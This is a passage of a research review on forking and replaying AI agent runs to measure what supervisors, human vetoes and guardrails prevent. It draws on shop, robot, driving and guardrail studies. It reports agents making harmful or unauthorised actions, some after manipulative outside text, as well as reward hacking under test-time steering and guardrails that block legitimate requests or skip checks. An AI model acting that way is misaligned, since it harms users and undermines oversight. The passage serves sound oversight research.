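Running the extra branches roughly doubled the resources needed to collect data. In a separate experiment with four possible actions, the researchers ran only a quarter of the extra branches, concentrating on cases where the predictions were most uncertain, and kept 92% of the gain. Choosing branches this way could also help an experimenter who lacks the resources to fork every proposed deletion.

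### Replacing one action

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied a more limited intervention. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where a worker agent issues refunds, cancels orders, adjusts stock and writes to customers. Every tool gives the same result for the same input, so the only randomness after a fork comes from the worker's model. Before each intervention, the software re-executes the prefix and checks that every observation matches the recorded one exactly.

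A second language model, the diagnoser, reads a worker's failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The worker then continues alone from that step, five times with the replacement action and five times with its original action as a placebo. The score is the difference in success rates, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair. The diagnoser can't pass instructions to the worker, because the software discards or shortens any free text in the replacement action.

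To select persistent failures, Canale and Soulis considered a run only if the worker failed the same task in at least two of three attempts. They then restarted each of these runs five times at its first irreversible action and kept it only if the worker recovered at most once. This left 62 failures, with an average recovery rate of 3.5% at that step.

Recovery was much more common at other steps in the same runs. When the researchers picked a random step and repeated the worker's original action, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. The filter had tested only one step per run, and some runs probably passed it because the worker was unlucky in those five attempts. Subtracting the placebo removes these recoveries and leaves the random restarts with a score of −0.6 points.

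Thirteen models acted as diagnosers. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2. None of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the order of the models means little. There is much stronger evidence that a single well-chosen action can rescue many of these runs, since even the lowest-scoring model reached 32.3 points.

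One run shows how an intervention can do harm. The worker had issued several refunds for late deliveries and then sent the customer an e-mail that failed the final check. Nine diagnosers replaced the e-mail, and 43 of their 45 continuations succeeded, compared with one in five for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead went back one step and changed a refund from €2.66 to €12.26. All five of its continuations failed, although the worker succeeded in three of five when it repeated its original refund. The check had found nothing wrong with the original refunds, so the replacement overpaid the customer, and the worker had no tool for taking money back.

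### Intervening too early

Canale and Soulis also tested supervision during a run. A supervisor model followed a recorded run and saw each irreversible action before it took effect, but not how the run ended. It could replace at most one action per run and had to let the others go ahead. The 87 runs were the 62 stubborn failures and 25 runs in which the worker nearly always succeeded.

Four models did both jobs, so their scores on the same 62 failures are comparable:

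| Model | Diagnosis after the run | Live supervision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol did significantly worse live, by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 5 to 23). The narrower choice of steps doesn't explain this, because in 90% of its diagnoses after the run, it chose a step at which a live supervisor could have acted.

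GPT-6.1 Sol's live interventions came earlier than those of the other supervisors, on average less than a third of the way through the run. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step that it named in its later diagnosis. It also made the worker read something, such as a policy or an order, in 81% of its interventions, compared with 41% to 48% for the others. Canale and Soulis suggest that an early reading step leaves the later decision to the worker, which can then repeat its mistake.

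Reading a document changes nothing in the shop's records, so it can help only by changing what the worker does next. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes the general case, in which a step has almost no direct effect but a large total effect because it changes a later choice. The total effect then depends on how reliably the agent makes that choice.

Suppose the worker has three refunds left to calculate and, after reading the policy, gets each one right 80% of the time. If it is made to read the policy before the first refund, all three are correct in 0.8³ = 51% of continuations. If it has already issued the first two correctly, replacing the third with the right amount makes the run succeed every time. But if one of the first two was wrong, the run fails even with the third corrected. A later intervention leaves the agent fewer decisions to get wrong, but it may come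 after mistakes that it can't fix.

This explanation fits the data, but the timing was not randomized. GPT-6.1 Sol chose when to act and what to do, so the runs where it acted early may have differed from the rest in other ways. An experimenter could test the explanation by inserting the same reading step at several points of one run.

The result also depends on the supervisor being limited to one intervention. A supervisor who could intervene again could make the worker read the policy and later correct a wrong refund, so acting early would have less of a downside. Canale and Soulis measured the effect of an intervention when nobody intervenes again.

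Acting early can also mean fixing an error that the agent would have fixed by itself. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of earlier and later errors in the same task and found that agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors without help. The share was 76.0% when both errors had the same type and 47.5% when they didn't. These are observations of ordinary runs, so the higher rate may reflect the kinds of error that tend to recur rather than anything the agents learned from the earlier error.

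The live scores would be much lower in ordinary use, where most runs go well. Canale and Soulis subtract 5 points for every intervention, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest net score, 29.1 points per run. If one run in ten were heading for such a failure, instead of 62 in 87, its net score would be about 4, assuming the same effects and intervention rates. False alarms did no measurable damage in this shop, because the worker usually completed the task anyway. They would do damage where a wrong replacement is as costly as the €12.26 refund.

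### How far a change spreads

A change at the fork sometimes disappears within a few steps and sometimes alters the whole run. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) restored committees of language-model agents to the point just before one member spoke. In 15 continuations, the researchers changed that member's text at a place where two next tokens were almost equally likely. Later wording differed in all 15, but a member's preference or decision changed in only four, and the final decision changed in three. Unchanged replays typically produced no later differences. The researchers selected these 15 cases because the text changed, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often a small change matters.

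In *AndroidFlux* (2026), agents that operate a phone took over from saved points before, at and just after the first error in a run. They succeeded less often when they inherited the error. A single recovery action could greatly change what happened next, but the effect depended on the action and the agent. The effect of a correction measured with one agent may therefore not hold for another, even from the same saved state.

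*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) studied agents that act on outdated information, and compared paired runs with and without a fresh observation. Refreshing made some tasks succeed and others fail, and an average can hide such opposite effects. A rule for choosing when to refresh raised success by 3.00 percentage points over 300 episodes. The researchers also varied the refresh itself, and found that the benefit didn't come only from the new information. If they had only compared runs with and without a refresh, they would have attributed the whole gain to that information.

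Other forks change only what the agent is shown, as Min and colleagues did with the agent's history in AppWorld. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of ten documents from a search agent's results and continues the run from that step. The paper attributes any later change in the agent's behavior entirely to the missing document, but the agent might also have acted differently by chance if rerun from that step with all ten documents.

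### Forks that count safety violations

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used forks to train a simulated household robot controlled by a vision-language model. The robot's tasks are ordinary, such as putting a peach on a plate, and the violations are things nobody asked for, such as touching an electrical outlet with wet hands or leaving the sink running. These violations are close to the kind of harm this report is concerned with.

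When a run violates a safety rule, another model identifies the step responsible and writes a short hint. The simulator returns to that step, and the robot's own model proposes a safer action using the hint. Lee and colleagues then remove the hint and train the model to prefer the safer action to the original one in the same situation.

These pairs can't be used to estimate an intervention's effect because they are selected for success. Each pair starts from a run that went wrong, and a judge model keeps it only if the alternative resolves the violation and still makes progress on the task. Alternatives that failed or caused new problems are excluded, so the safer action looks successful in every remaining pair.

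The evidence about safety comes from complete runs after training. The trained model completed nine of 32 test tasks without a violation (28.1%), up from one (3.1%) before training. Unsafe completions fell from 20 to 10, and total completions fell from 21 to 19. Lee and colleagues used the same 32 tasks to choose which version of the trained model to keep, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated. However, on 138 variants with unfamiliar objects, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 4.8% to 46.9%.

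Training on whole safe and unsafe runs instead, with the same method and amount of data, produced no safe completions on the 32 tasks. These runs differ at many steps, and the training doesn't isolate the difference that made one of them unsafe. This result supports the case for comparing actions from a shared state, although simply imitating the safer actions produced seven safe completions.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measures harm more directly. A robot's control model proposes up to 75 candidate actions at each decision, and an imperfect verifier helps choose among them. In one condition, the researchers tried every candidate in the simulator and recorded whether it broke a safety constraint. This amounts to a fork with one branch per candidate. Each branch lasted only five control steps, so the experiment measured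 only immediate harm.

The researchers also applied a rule that discards every candidate action with a predicted violation. With five candidates, the rule left no action at 268 decisions, but with 50 it always left at least one. The rule was applied to saved decisions from robots that had chosen in another way, so the analysis can't show what a robot would have encountered after standing still at those decisions.

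Short branches can miss much of the harm. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in long conversations where users or documents tried to get them to break a policy. GPT-4o took an unsafe action in 5% of runs when the conversation stopped after one turn, 17% after eight turns and 22% at full length. It did so half as often, in 11% of runs, when the simulated user ignored its replies instead of adapting to them.

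BLINDSPOT's design also allows counterfactual branches, in which someone intervenes differently at a chosen point. Its template has labels for whether a branch was executed, validated or only estimated. None of the reported results come from such branches, so the benchmark doesn't yet provide evidence about the effect of an intervention. Hostile users requested many of the harms in the benchmark, so those harms aren't side effects.

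### What the outcomes leave out

The experiments that ran or tried several branches measured very different things:

| Study | What differed at the fork | Outcome | Harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Calibration Is Not Control* | Continue, hand over or quit | Task success minus costs | No |
| Canale and Soulis | Original or replaced action | Exact check of the final records | Only as part of pass or fail |
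| *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* | Old or refreshed observation | Task success | No |
| *AndroidFlux* | Saved point before, at or after an error | Task success | No |
| *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* | Original or altered text | Later preferences and decisions | No |
| *Bridge Evidence* | With or without one document | Quality of search and reasoning | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Unsafe action or safer alternative | Training data for the robot | In complete runs after training |
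| *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* | Candidate robot actions | Constraint violations | For five control steps |

Related work also commonly focuses on success. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes several methods that replace a step, re-execute the rest of the run, and evaluate the result by whether the agent reaches its goal.

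Task success can be a poor measure of harm. In ALFWorld, an irreversible mistake lowers the score only if it keeps the agent from finishing the chore. Canale and Soulis come closer to measuring harm, because their check compares refunds to the cent and would reject a run with an extra cancellation. But the check doesn't distinguish a run that pays the wrong customer from one that forgets an e-mail, since both fail. They label the supervisors' scores as damage prevented, although part of what the supervisors prevented was unfinished work. The check also requires certain e-mails to have been sent, but it doesn't rule out messages to people who should never have received them.

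None of these experiments counts the opportunities for harm that arise later in each branch, so they can't separate a change in the agent's behaviour from a change in its circumstances. Sawarni and colleagues explain their definitions with the example of reviewing order cancellations, where the outcome is also task success.

Canale and Soulis's shop could supply much of what is missing. Its software already stops at every irreversible action, on average 17 times per run. Researchers could count these actions in both branches after the fork and compare each refund, cancellation and stock change with the correct final records. This would separate the wrong refunds that an intervention prevented from those the worker made later, and show whether the worker had more chances to make wrong refunds.

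## What would have happened without the human veto

In the experiments described so far, researchers could run every branch they wanted to compare. In ordinary use, when a person vetoes an action, the agent continues without it, and only that branch runs. A company may know from its logs that its reviewers rejected 500 deletions last month, but not how many would have destroyed something someone needed.

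### Vetoes hide the outcomes they prevent

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and bail is the usual example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how judges weigh the risk that a defendant will miss the court date or commit another crime before the trial. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have done either. Anyone who wants to improve how decisions are made has the same problem, because the data for judging the new method come from the old one, as D’Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

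*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem as an equation:

Y = Z × Y*

For an agent, Y* is the harm a proposed action would do if it went ahead, Z is 1 if the reviewer allows the action and 0 if the reviewer vetoes it, and Y is the recorded harm. A vetoed action has a recorded harm of zero, whether it would have deleted a year's work or only cleared a cache.

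Suppose a reviewer sees 100 proposed deletions and vetoes 40, and 3 of the 60 she allows do harm. Her vetoes may have stopped anywhere from 0 to 40 harmful deletions. She presumably vetoed the deletions that looked dangerous, so the harm rate among them should be higher than the 5% among those she allowed, and applying that 5% to the vetoed deletions, which gives two, should underestimate the harm she prevented. Comparing only deletions that look alike in the log doesn't fully solve this, because she may have known something that isn't in the log, such as a colleague's remark that a folder matters. When the reviewer has such knowledge, the data generally support only a range of answers.

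Differences between reviewers can narrow the range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that an outcome hidden under one decision-maker might have been visible under another. Suppose a more lenient reviewer receives another 100 deletions from the same source, assigned at random. He vetoes only 10, and 12 of the 90 he allows do harm, so his group contains between 12 and 22 harmful deletions. Apart from chance, her group contains the same number. She let 3 through, so she stopped between 9 and 19 harmful deletions. Allowing every deletion would reveal the exact number, and an allow branch in a sandbox does this without the damage.

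A vetoed agent goes on working and may do harm somewhere else, whereas a detained defendant can't miss a court date. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes selective labels, where some decisions leave the outcome unrecorded, from intervention effects, where the decision changes the outcome and people see only the changed one. Vetoing an agent's action involves both. The range of 9 to 19 covers only the gross harm averted by blocking the deletions, and leaves out any harm from what the agent did instead.

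### What 1,745 blocked decisions leave open

The guardrail in *POLAR* refuses actions that an agent couldn't undo. Before each call that would change something, it looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse the change and scores that sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step. It refuses the original call if it finds no sequence or the score is below 0.80. The researchers tested it on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company.

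In 910 of the 1,745 blocked decisions, the guardrail found no way to reverse the action. In 833, the action had an effect outside the system, such as a delivery or a message, and in the other 2 the search went too deep. None of these reasons implies that the action was wrong. For example, an agent may properly cancel a booking at the customer's request even though the cancellation is hard to reverse. The most blocks for any one tool and model were the 150 for GPT-OSS-120B's use of the tool that handles returns of delivered goods, and the paper notes that such returns can be legitimate requests. The log may also count one intended action several times if the agent retries it.

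The guardrail had a mixed effect on task reward, which measures success rather than harm. Reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. GPT-OSS-120B's average reward in the shop fell from 0.455 to 0.213, while a small Qwen model's reward on the airline tasks rose from 0.351 to 0.462.

Even the airline gains don't show that the guardrail picked out dangerous actions. In one test, the researchers removed most of the information the guardrail uses to find reversals, so it refused nearly every call that would change anything. The Qwen model's reward rose by 0.087 with this version, compared with 0.080 with the full guardrail in the same set of tests. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the two versions may be equally good. Presumably an agent that can change almost nothing still passes the tasks in which it should turn the customer down.

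The guardrail also has an advisory setting, in which it records its verdict and lets the action go ahead. In a test environment, an experimenter could use this setting to see what the flagged actions do and label each one harmful or harmless. This would show how many of them do harm, but not what agents do after a refusal. The paper doesn't report such a test, and it withholds its comparison of the settings because the archived results conflict.

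### Test drives without the takeover

During tests of self-driving cars, a trained operator sits behind the wheel and takes over when the car seems about to do something dangerous. Engineers have long had to work out what would have happened otherwise, which they do by simulating the drive as if the operator had not taken over.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports on Waymo's cars near Phoenix, Arizona. The cars drove 6.1 million miles with an operator in 2019, and 65,000 miles without one between January 2019 and September 2020. They had 18 actual contacts with other road users, some very minor. In simulation, another 29 would have happened if the operator had not taken over. The rate is about 3 contacts per million miles counting only the actual ones, and nearly 8 including the simulated ones.

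The two groups also consisted of different kinds of contact:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, such as at a crossing or turn | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In all 14 actual rear-end collisions, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which an operator can probably do little to prevent. The takeovers prevented most of the angled collisions and sideswipes, so these appear almost only in the simulations. Counting only actual contacts would therefore have made being hit from behind look like the cars' main problem. Of the eight most severe events, in which an airbag went off or would have, five occurred only in simulation.

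Counting takeovers would have been even more misleading. Operators take over for many reasons, few of them related to safety, and more than 99.9% of takeovers prevented no contact, according to simulations of what would have happened without them.

The engineers first simulate the car. They give the driving software the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data from the moment before the takeover, and let it drive on for a few seconds. They use the version of the software that was running at the time. A newer version would do better partly because the engineers had learned from these takeovers. An experimenter who replays vetoes with a newer language model would have a similar problem if the developer had trained it on those incidents.

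Next, the engineers check whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. But the recorded road users were reacting to the operator's driving. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo car that starts to slow down for a pedestrian who turns out not to be crossing. The operator takes over and drives on at the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the Waymo car slows down and the recorded car behind runs into it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

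When the engineers find an overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded path with a model of how people avoid collisions. After a typical response time, the simulated road user brakes or swerves as hard as a person could. If the vehicles still touch, the engineers count a contact and estimate its severity.

This order of steps can bias the count downwards, because the engineers apply the behaviour models only after the simulation finds an overlap. The models can therefore remove contacts from the count but can't add any. Suppose an operator brakes suddenly and the driver behind changes lanes. Without the takeover, the Waymo car might have braked a moment later, and the driver behind might have stayed in the lane and hit it. In the recording that driver has left the lane, so the simulation finds no overlap and the engineers never model the driver's reaction.

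A second bias comes from giving each driver a single fixed response. Suppose the other driver had a 30% chance of reacting too slowly in each of ten similar takeovers. The expected number of collisions is three, but a simulation with a typical driver produces none, because that driver brakes in time in all ten cases. If the chance were 70%, the simulation would produce ten collisions instead of the expected seven. Schwall and colleagues chose fixed responses for simplicity and mention that engineers could simulate a range of responses instead. They describe the results as "informative, but not definitive".

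Waymo considered neither simulation nor driving sufficient by itself for deciding whether its cars were ready, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). It used a closed test track to check assumptions in the simulator, such as that a simulated car brakes as hard as a real one.

### Simulated people who avoid every accident

A driving simulator can hide danger if its simulated drivers are too cautious. In *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), researchers copied a simulated scene with two cars and made the front car brake in the copy. A standard model of driver behaviour controlled the following car. With the model's default settings, a pilot test produced no collisions because the simulated driver always kept a very large distance. The researchers then varied the drivers from timid to aggressive over 700 scenarios, which gave 4,200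 braking forks. They also recorded the smallest gap between the cars to capture near misses.

Learned simulators can make the same error in stranger ways. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) examined models that generate what will happen next in a traffic scene. In one scene that should have ended in a collision with a van, the model Vista made the van vanish. Another model, GEM, stopped its own car, although the researchers had specified that it drive on. When a car was about to run into the one ahead, Vista made the front car keep pace and GEM made it accelerate away.

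A language model that plays a colleague or an outside service in an agent experiment could go wrong in a similar way. When an agent deletes somebody's folder, the simulated colleague might reply that there is another copy. The allow branch would then show no harm, and the veto would seem to have prevented nothing. Varying the simulated people's behaviour, as the car-following study did, would show how much the result depends on it.

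Experimenters can also test the simulated people directly. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) makes an automated car depart from its recorded route and checks whether the simulated road users respond reasonably. It counts a collision with the automated car only if the simulated road user was at fault. It also records whether simulated road users hit one another, leave the road or accelerate in physically impossible ways. These last three measures catch simulated drivers who avoid the automated car by doing something no real driver would do.

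Schwall and colleagues consider it feasible to model people's reactions because their driving simulations last only seconds. An agent may continue for hundreds of steps after a veto, which makes those reactions harder to model. But software is easier to copy than traffic, so a sandbox can run the blocked deletion command on a copy of the files, and only people and outside services need to be simulated.

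To apply the driving method to an agent, an experimenter saves the state whenever a person vetoes an action, then later restores it in a sandbox and lets the action go ahead. The experimenter should also run the veto branch in the sandbox, so that the two branches differ only in the veto. If agents in the sandboxed veto branch behave differently than they did after the real vetoes, the sandbox or its simulated people may be at fault. The result applies only to vetoed actions, not to harmful actions that the reviewer wrongly allowed.

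### Doing nothing as a baseline

Research on side effects has faced a similar choice of what to compare an agent's behaviour with. Some researchers try to prevent side effects by penalising an agent for changing the world more than necessary. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write such a penalty as

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ × d(s, b)

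Here R_spec is the reward the designer specified for the task, d measures how far the current state s is from a baseline state b, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Early work used the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. Turner and colleagues later introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would follow if the agent did nothing from the previous state onward. Suppose an agent has deleted one folder and now deletes a second. The penalty for this step covers the loss of both folders under the inaction baseline, but only the second under the stepwise baseline, because the first is already gone whether or not the agent acts now. A veto at a fork resembles the stepwise baseline, since both branches inherit everything the agent did earlier.

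The choice of baseline affects what the agent learns to do. Lindner and colleagues repeat an example from Krakovna and colleagues, in which an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. After collecting its reward, the agent can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, but also the incentive to undo harmful effects of the agent's actions. In another example, an agent leaves the house to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door, and closing it afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty.

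In the door example, the vase is still standing right after the agent opens the door, so researchers have to simulate what happens next to see it fall. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent does nothing more during the simulation. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that has just jumped may then be unable to land. They suggest letting the agent keep following its current policy instead, which is what an experimenter does when running continuations from a fork.

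Letting the agent do nothing after the fork would distort the measured effect of a veto. In the constructed server example, the later harms would disappear from both branches, and the veto would appear to prevent 40 harms instead of 20. The veto could also appear to prevent a harm that the agent would have repaired. For example, an agent might propose stopping a database to move its files and then restart it. If the simulated agent does nothing after stopping the database, the database stays down, and a veto appears to have prevented a long outage.

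Inaction is not always safe either. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a highway will probably crash if its driving system does nothing. Similarly, if an agent has already stopped the database, vetoing the command to restart it prolongs the outage. An experimenter who assumes that a veto has no consequences will miss this harm. More generally, Chen notes that the difference in risk between acting and not acting is undefined until someone specifies both the alternative to the action and how the agent behaves afterwards.

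### How runs ended after a block

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, followed agents after the block until the run ended. They tested a guardrail called AttriGuard on 14 tasks in which the user had authorised a specific sensitive action, such as a payment to a named person. In some runs, the agent also read outside text that conflicted with the user's instructions. They ran each version five times with the guardrail and five times without it.

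In the runs with conflicting text, the guardrail blocked 13 proposals for an unauthorised action. In 12 of these cases, the agent later did what the user had authorised. The guardrail also blocked 9 proposals for an authorised action, and none of those runs ended with the authorised outcome. Blocking therefore often redirected an agent that had proposed an unauthorised action, but agents didn't recover when it stopped an authorised one.

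These counts are very small. Even if the cases were independent, the true shares could be as low as 64% for the first group and 66% for the second, and the cases aren't fully independent because they come from repeated runs of at most 14 tasks. Nobody replayed these runs from the same point without the block, so some of the 12 agents might have gone on to the authorised action anyway.

Comparing complete runs gives better evidence about the guardrail as a whole. With conflicting text, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the guardrail and 2 of 70 with it, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The authorised outcome occurred in 38 runs without the guardrail and 47 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

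In a separate test of single decisions, the same guardrail blocked 47% of authorised actions and 36% of unauthorised ones, a difference that may be due to chance. These block rates don't suggest that the guardrail would make unauthorised outcomes so much rarer. The researchers had predicted that conflicting text would lead the guardrail to prevent more authorised outcomes, but the estimate went in the opposite direction.

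Ahad and colleagues also found that one block could affect later oversight. In 18 of 168 sensitive calls, the tested version of the guardrail skipped its usual check, each time directly after an intervention. In 15 of these cases the agent did what the user had authorised or something equivalent, in two it caused the unauthorised outcome, and in one it did neither. Experimenters who assume that oversight works the same way after a veto as before it should therefore test that assumption.

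These unauthorised actions came from misleading text, not from the agent's own carelessness. Agents might recover less often from wrong actions they thought of themselves, because the reason for choosing the action remains after it is blocked.

### What the agent receives instead of its action

An experiment on vetoes has to specify what replaces the blocked action. The simplest choice is a bare refusal, but the tests in *LEANGUARD* showed that agents often retry the same call when they get no explanation. *POLAR* replaces the agent's message with a fixed refusal. AgentWatcher, another guardrail that Ahad and colleagues tested, cancels the call and deletes earlier tool results from the agent's history, so the agent has to continue without information it had already gathered. With AgentWatcher on, attacks succeeded in none of 200 test cases, compared with 16% without it, but the agents' rate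 of useful results fell from 60% to 28%. The test doesn't separate the effect of blocking calls from the effect of losing information.

Giving the agent a reason for a veto can affect its later actions as well as block the current one. "Permission denied" and "this folder belongs to the payroll team" block the same deletion, but the second message may also keep the agent out of the payroll team's other folders. An experiment that uses refusals without reasons could therefore underestimate the benefit of reviewers who explain their decisions. A misleading reason could lead the agent to other harmful deletions. For example, an agent told only that a folder is too recent to delete may look for older ones, including somebody's archive.

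The reviewer can also replace the action with a safer one that serves the same purpose. Chen suggests saving a draft instead of sending an e-mail, or recording a proposed database change instead of making it. His framework sets each substitute in advance, so that the company running the agent can't choose the one that makes its risk look smallest. An experimenter should also set substitutes in advance, and should tell the agent that it has saved a draft. Otherwise the agent may act as if it had sent the message, and wait for a reply or tell the customer that everything is settled. The draft may also do harm after the run ends if somebody sends it without reading it.

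An experimenter can run each of these forms as its own branch from the same prefix. Comparing a bare refusal with an explained one shows what the explanation adds, and both can be compared with the same allow branch.

The experimenter also has to decide whether the reviewer can veto later actions. The rule should be the same in both branches, although it may take effect more often in one. In the constructed example, a vetoed agent meets three times as many later opportunities for harm, so a reviewer who checks each one has three times as much work. If the reviewer may intervene only once per run, as in Canale and Soulis's test of live supervision, the reviewer has no interventions left after the fork in the veto branch but still has one in the allow branch. The experiment then compares a veto now with a possible veto later, which may be exactly what a company wants to know but isn't the effect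 of adding a veto.

### Who plays the person

The experimenter imposes the veto at the fork, so no reviewer is needed there. But after the fork, the agent may ask the user a question or propose another risky action, and somebody has to respond. If the same person responds in both branches, they will remember the first while responding in the second. For example, a reviewer who has just seen the agent destroy a backup in the allow branch will watch for backups in the veto branch.

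Using a different person for each branch avoids this, but people differ in strictness. In the constructed example, a strict reviewer who prevents half of the later harms changes the totals as follows:

| Reviewer after the fork | Harms after permission | Harms after a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient (prevents nothing) | 50 | 30 |
| Strict (prevents half of the later harms) | 45 | 15 |

If the same kind of reviewer handles both branches, the veto prevents 20 or 30 harms, depending on which kind. If the strict reviewer handles the allow branch and the lenient one handles the veto branch, the veto seems to prevent only 15, and with the roles reversed it seems to prevent 35. The experimenter should recruit many reviewers and assign them to continuations at random, so that their differences even out. Each reviewer should handle only one continuation from a given prefix.

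Reviewers brought in at the fork may still behave differently from the original reviewer. They read the earlier steps all at once and haven't spent an hour approving harmless requests. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all the permission prompts they see, but a new reviewer who knows this is an experiment may be much more attentive. Oversight after the fork would then look more effective than it is in practice.

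Memory and mood don't affect a fixed written rule, so the experimenter can apply it the same way in every continuation, and other researchers can repeat the experiment. *POLAR*'s threshold for reversibility is such a rule. But the experiment then measures the effect of a veto followed by that rule. If the rule blocks legitimate returns, it may send agents on detours that a sensible person would have prevented.

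Another option is to train a model to imitate a particular reviewer's past decisions, as Saunders and colleagues did in 2017 in early work on human intervention in agents' learning. The model can reproduce some of the reviewer's judgement and respond in thousands of continuations. However, it learns only from the record, so it can't imitate decisions that depended on unrecorded knowledge, and it has few examples of unusual situations. If the reviewer always vetoed deletions of shared folders, the model has no examples of how she would react in the allow branch, after such a deletion had gone through.

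A language model that plays the user can answer questions as well as approve or refuse. *POLAR* used a small Qwen model as the customer in all its tests, so the customer stayed the same while the agents varied. Another guardrail setting asks the customer to confirm a risky action and looks for words such as "yes" or "go ahead" in the reply. With this setting, the outcome would depend heavily on how readily the simulated customer agrees. Confirmation would be useless with a customer who approves everything and would look perfect with one who spots every mistake. The experimenter can test several simulated users, from careless to suspicious, and see whether the effect of the veto changes.

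Whichever replacement the experimenter chooses, they should compare some of its decisions with those of real people. Real reviewers can judge a random sample of the later proposals without seeing how the replacement responded. The experimenter should report agreement separately for each branch, because a replacement that agrees with people on the routine requests in the allow branch may disagree with them on the unusual requests that agents make after a veto. An average over both branches could hide this.

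## Replaying logged trajectories

Forking a run requires restoring its environment, but for most past runs nobody saved it. Companies usually have logs instead, which record each action an agent took and the result it received. These logs are easy to reuse and contain real work. But each log records only one path through a task, so its value for studying an intervention depends on how much of it still applies once the agent leaves that path.

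### Three uses of a log

The simplest way to use a logged trajectory is to give an agent the recorded history up to one step and ask for its next action, without executing it. Repeating this shows how often the agent would propose a deletion, for example, but not what the deletion would do.

An experimenter can also let the agent continue running with recorded tool results. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this mock replay. A new model receives exactly the same results as the old one, and the experimenter checks whether it draws the same conclusions at each step.

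Finally, the experimenter can use the log only to rebuild the state. They rerun the recorded actions in a sandbox, as in the prefix re-execution described earlier, and then let the agent act live in that sandbox.

| Use of the log | How long the recorded observations stay valid |
|---|---|
| Re-asking one step | Until the agent answers, which is when the test ends |
| Running on with recorded results | Until the agent departs from the log, and afterwards only where the departure makes no difference |
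| Rebuilding the state and going live | Until the fork, after which the agent receives new observations |

### Which recorded results survive a change

Suppose a logged agent on the shared server deleted a folder, checked the free space, read the company's retention policy and copied some files into the freed space. An experimenter replays the log but vetoes the deletion. The logged policy text is still correct, because the deletion didn't affect it. The logged free-space figure is wrong, even though checking free space changes nothing on the server. The logged success of the copy is also wrong, because the disk is still full. The logged result of a read-only call is therefore still valid after the replay diverges from the log only if what the call reads is the same in both branches.

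*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the recorded state alone doesn't show which later events become invalid when someone changes an earlier step. It recommends recording the inputs that each step used, so that software can repeat only the affected steps. *FullStack-Agent* (2026) doesn't need to identify the invalid results when it moves a recorded coding run to a new project folder, because it repeats every action that changes the project and recomputes the result of every action that inspects it.

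The experimenter also needs a rule for calls that have no counterpart in the log. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a fixed list of responses is not enough if the agent makes different queries. When the intervention is a veto, the choice of rule can determine the measured result, as it can with a mock. For example, a replay that stops at the first unmatched call leaves out any harm that would have come later.

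Some companies accept this limit. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes tests of customer-service agents at the bank Nubank, where tools that change something return synthetic responses and read-only lookups may stay live. A batch of 100 runs takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls. But they don't test persistent state or side effects, which researchers need to observe to study harm.

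### What an unguided log leaves out

In the constructed server example, agents met 10 high-risk opportunities after permission and 90 after a veto. Logs of the 100 unguided runs contain observations from only 10 such opportunities. For most of the others, the logs lack the folder listing the vetoed agent would have seen. Someone has to invent that listing, and what they invent helps determine whether the agent does harm.

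Collecting more unguided logs helps only a little. They may cover more of the server, but none shows what an agent does after a refusal.

The log is still useful for one step after a veto. The veto leaves the server as it was just before the proposed deletion, so the experimenter can add a refusal to the recorded history and ask for the agent's next action. If the agent asks to list the backups, that request is a valid sample of its reaction, but the replay cannot continue because the log cannot supply the listing.

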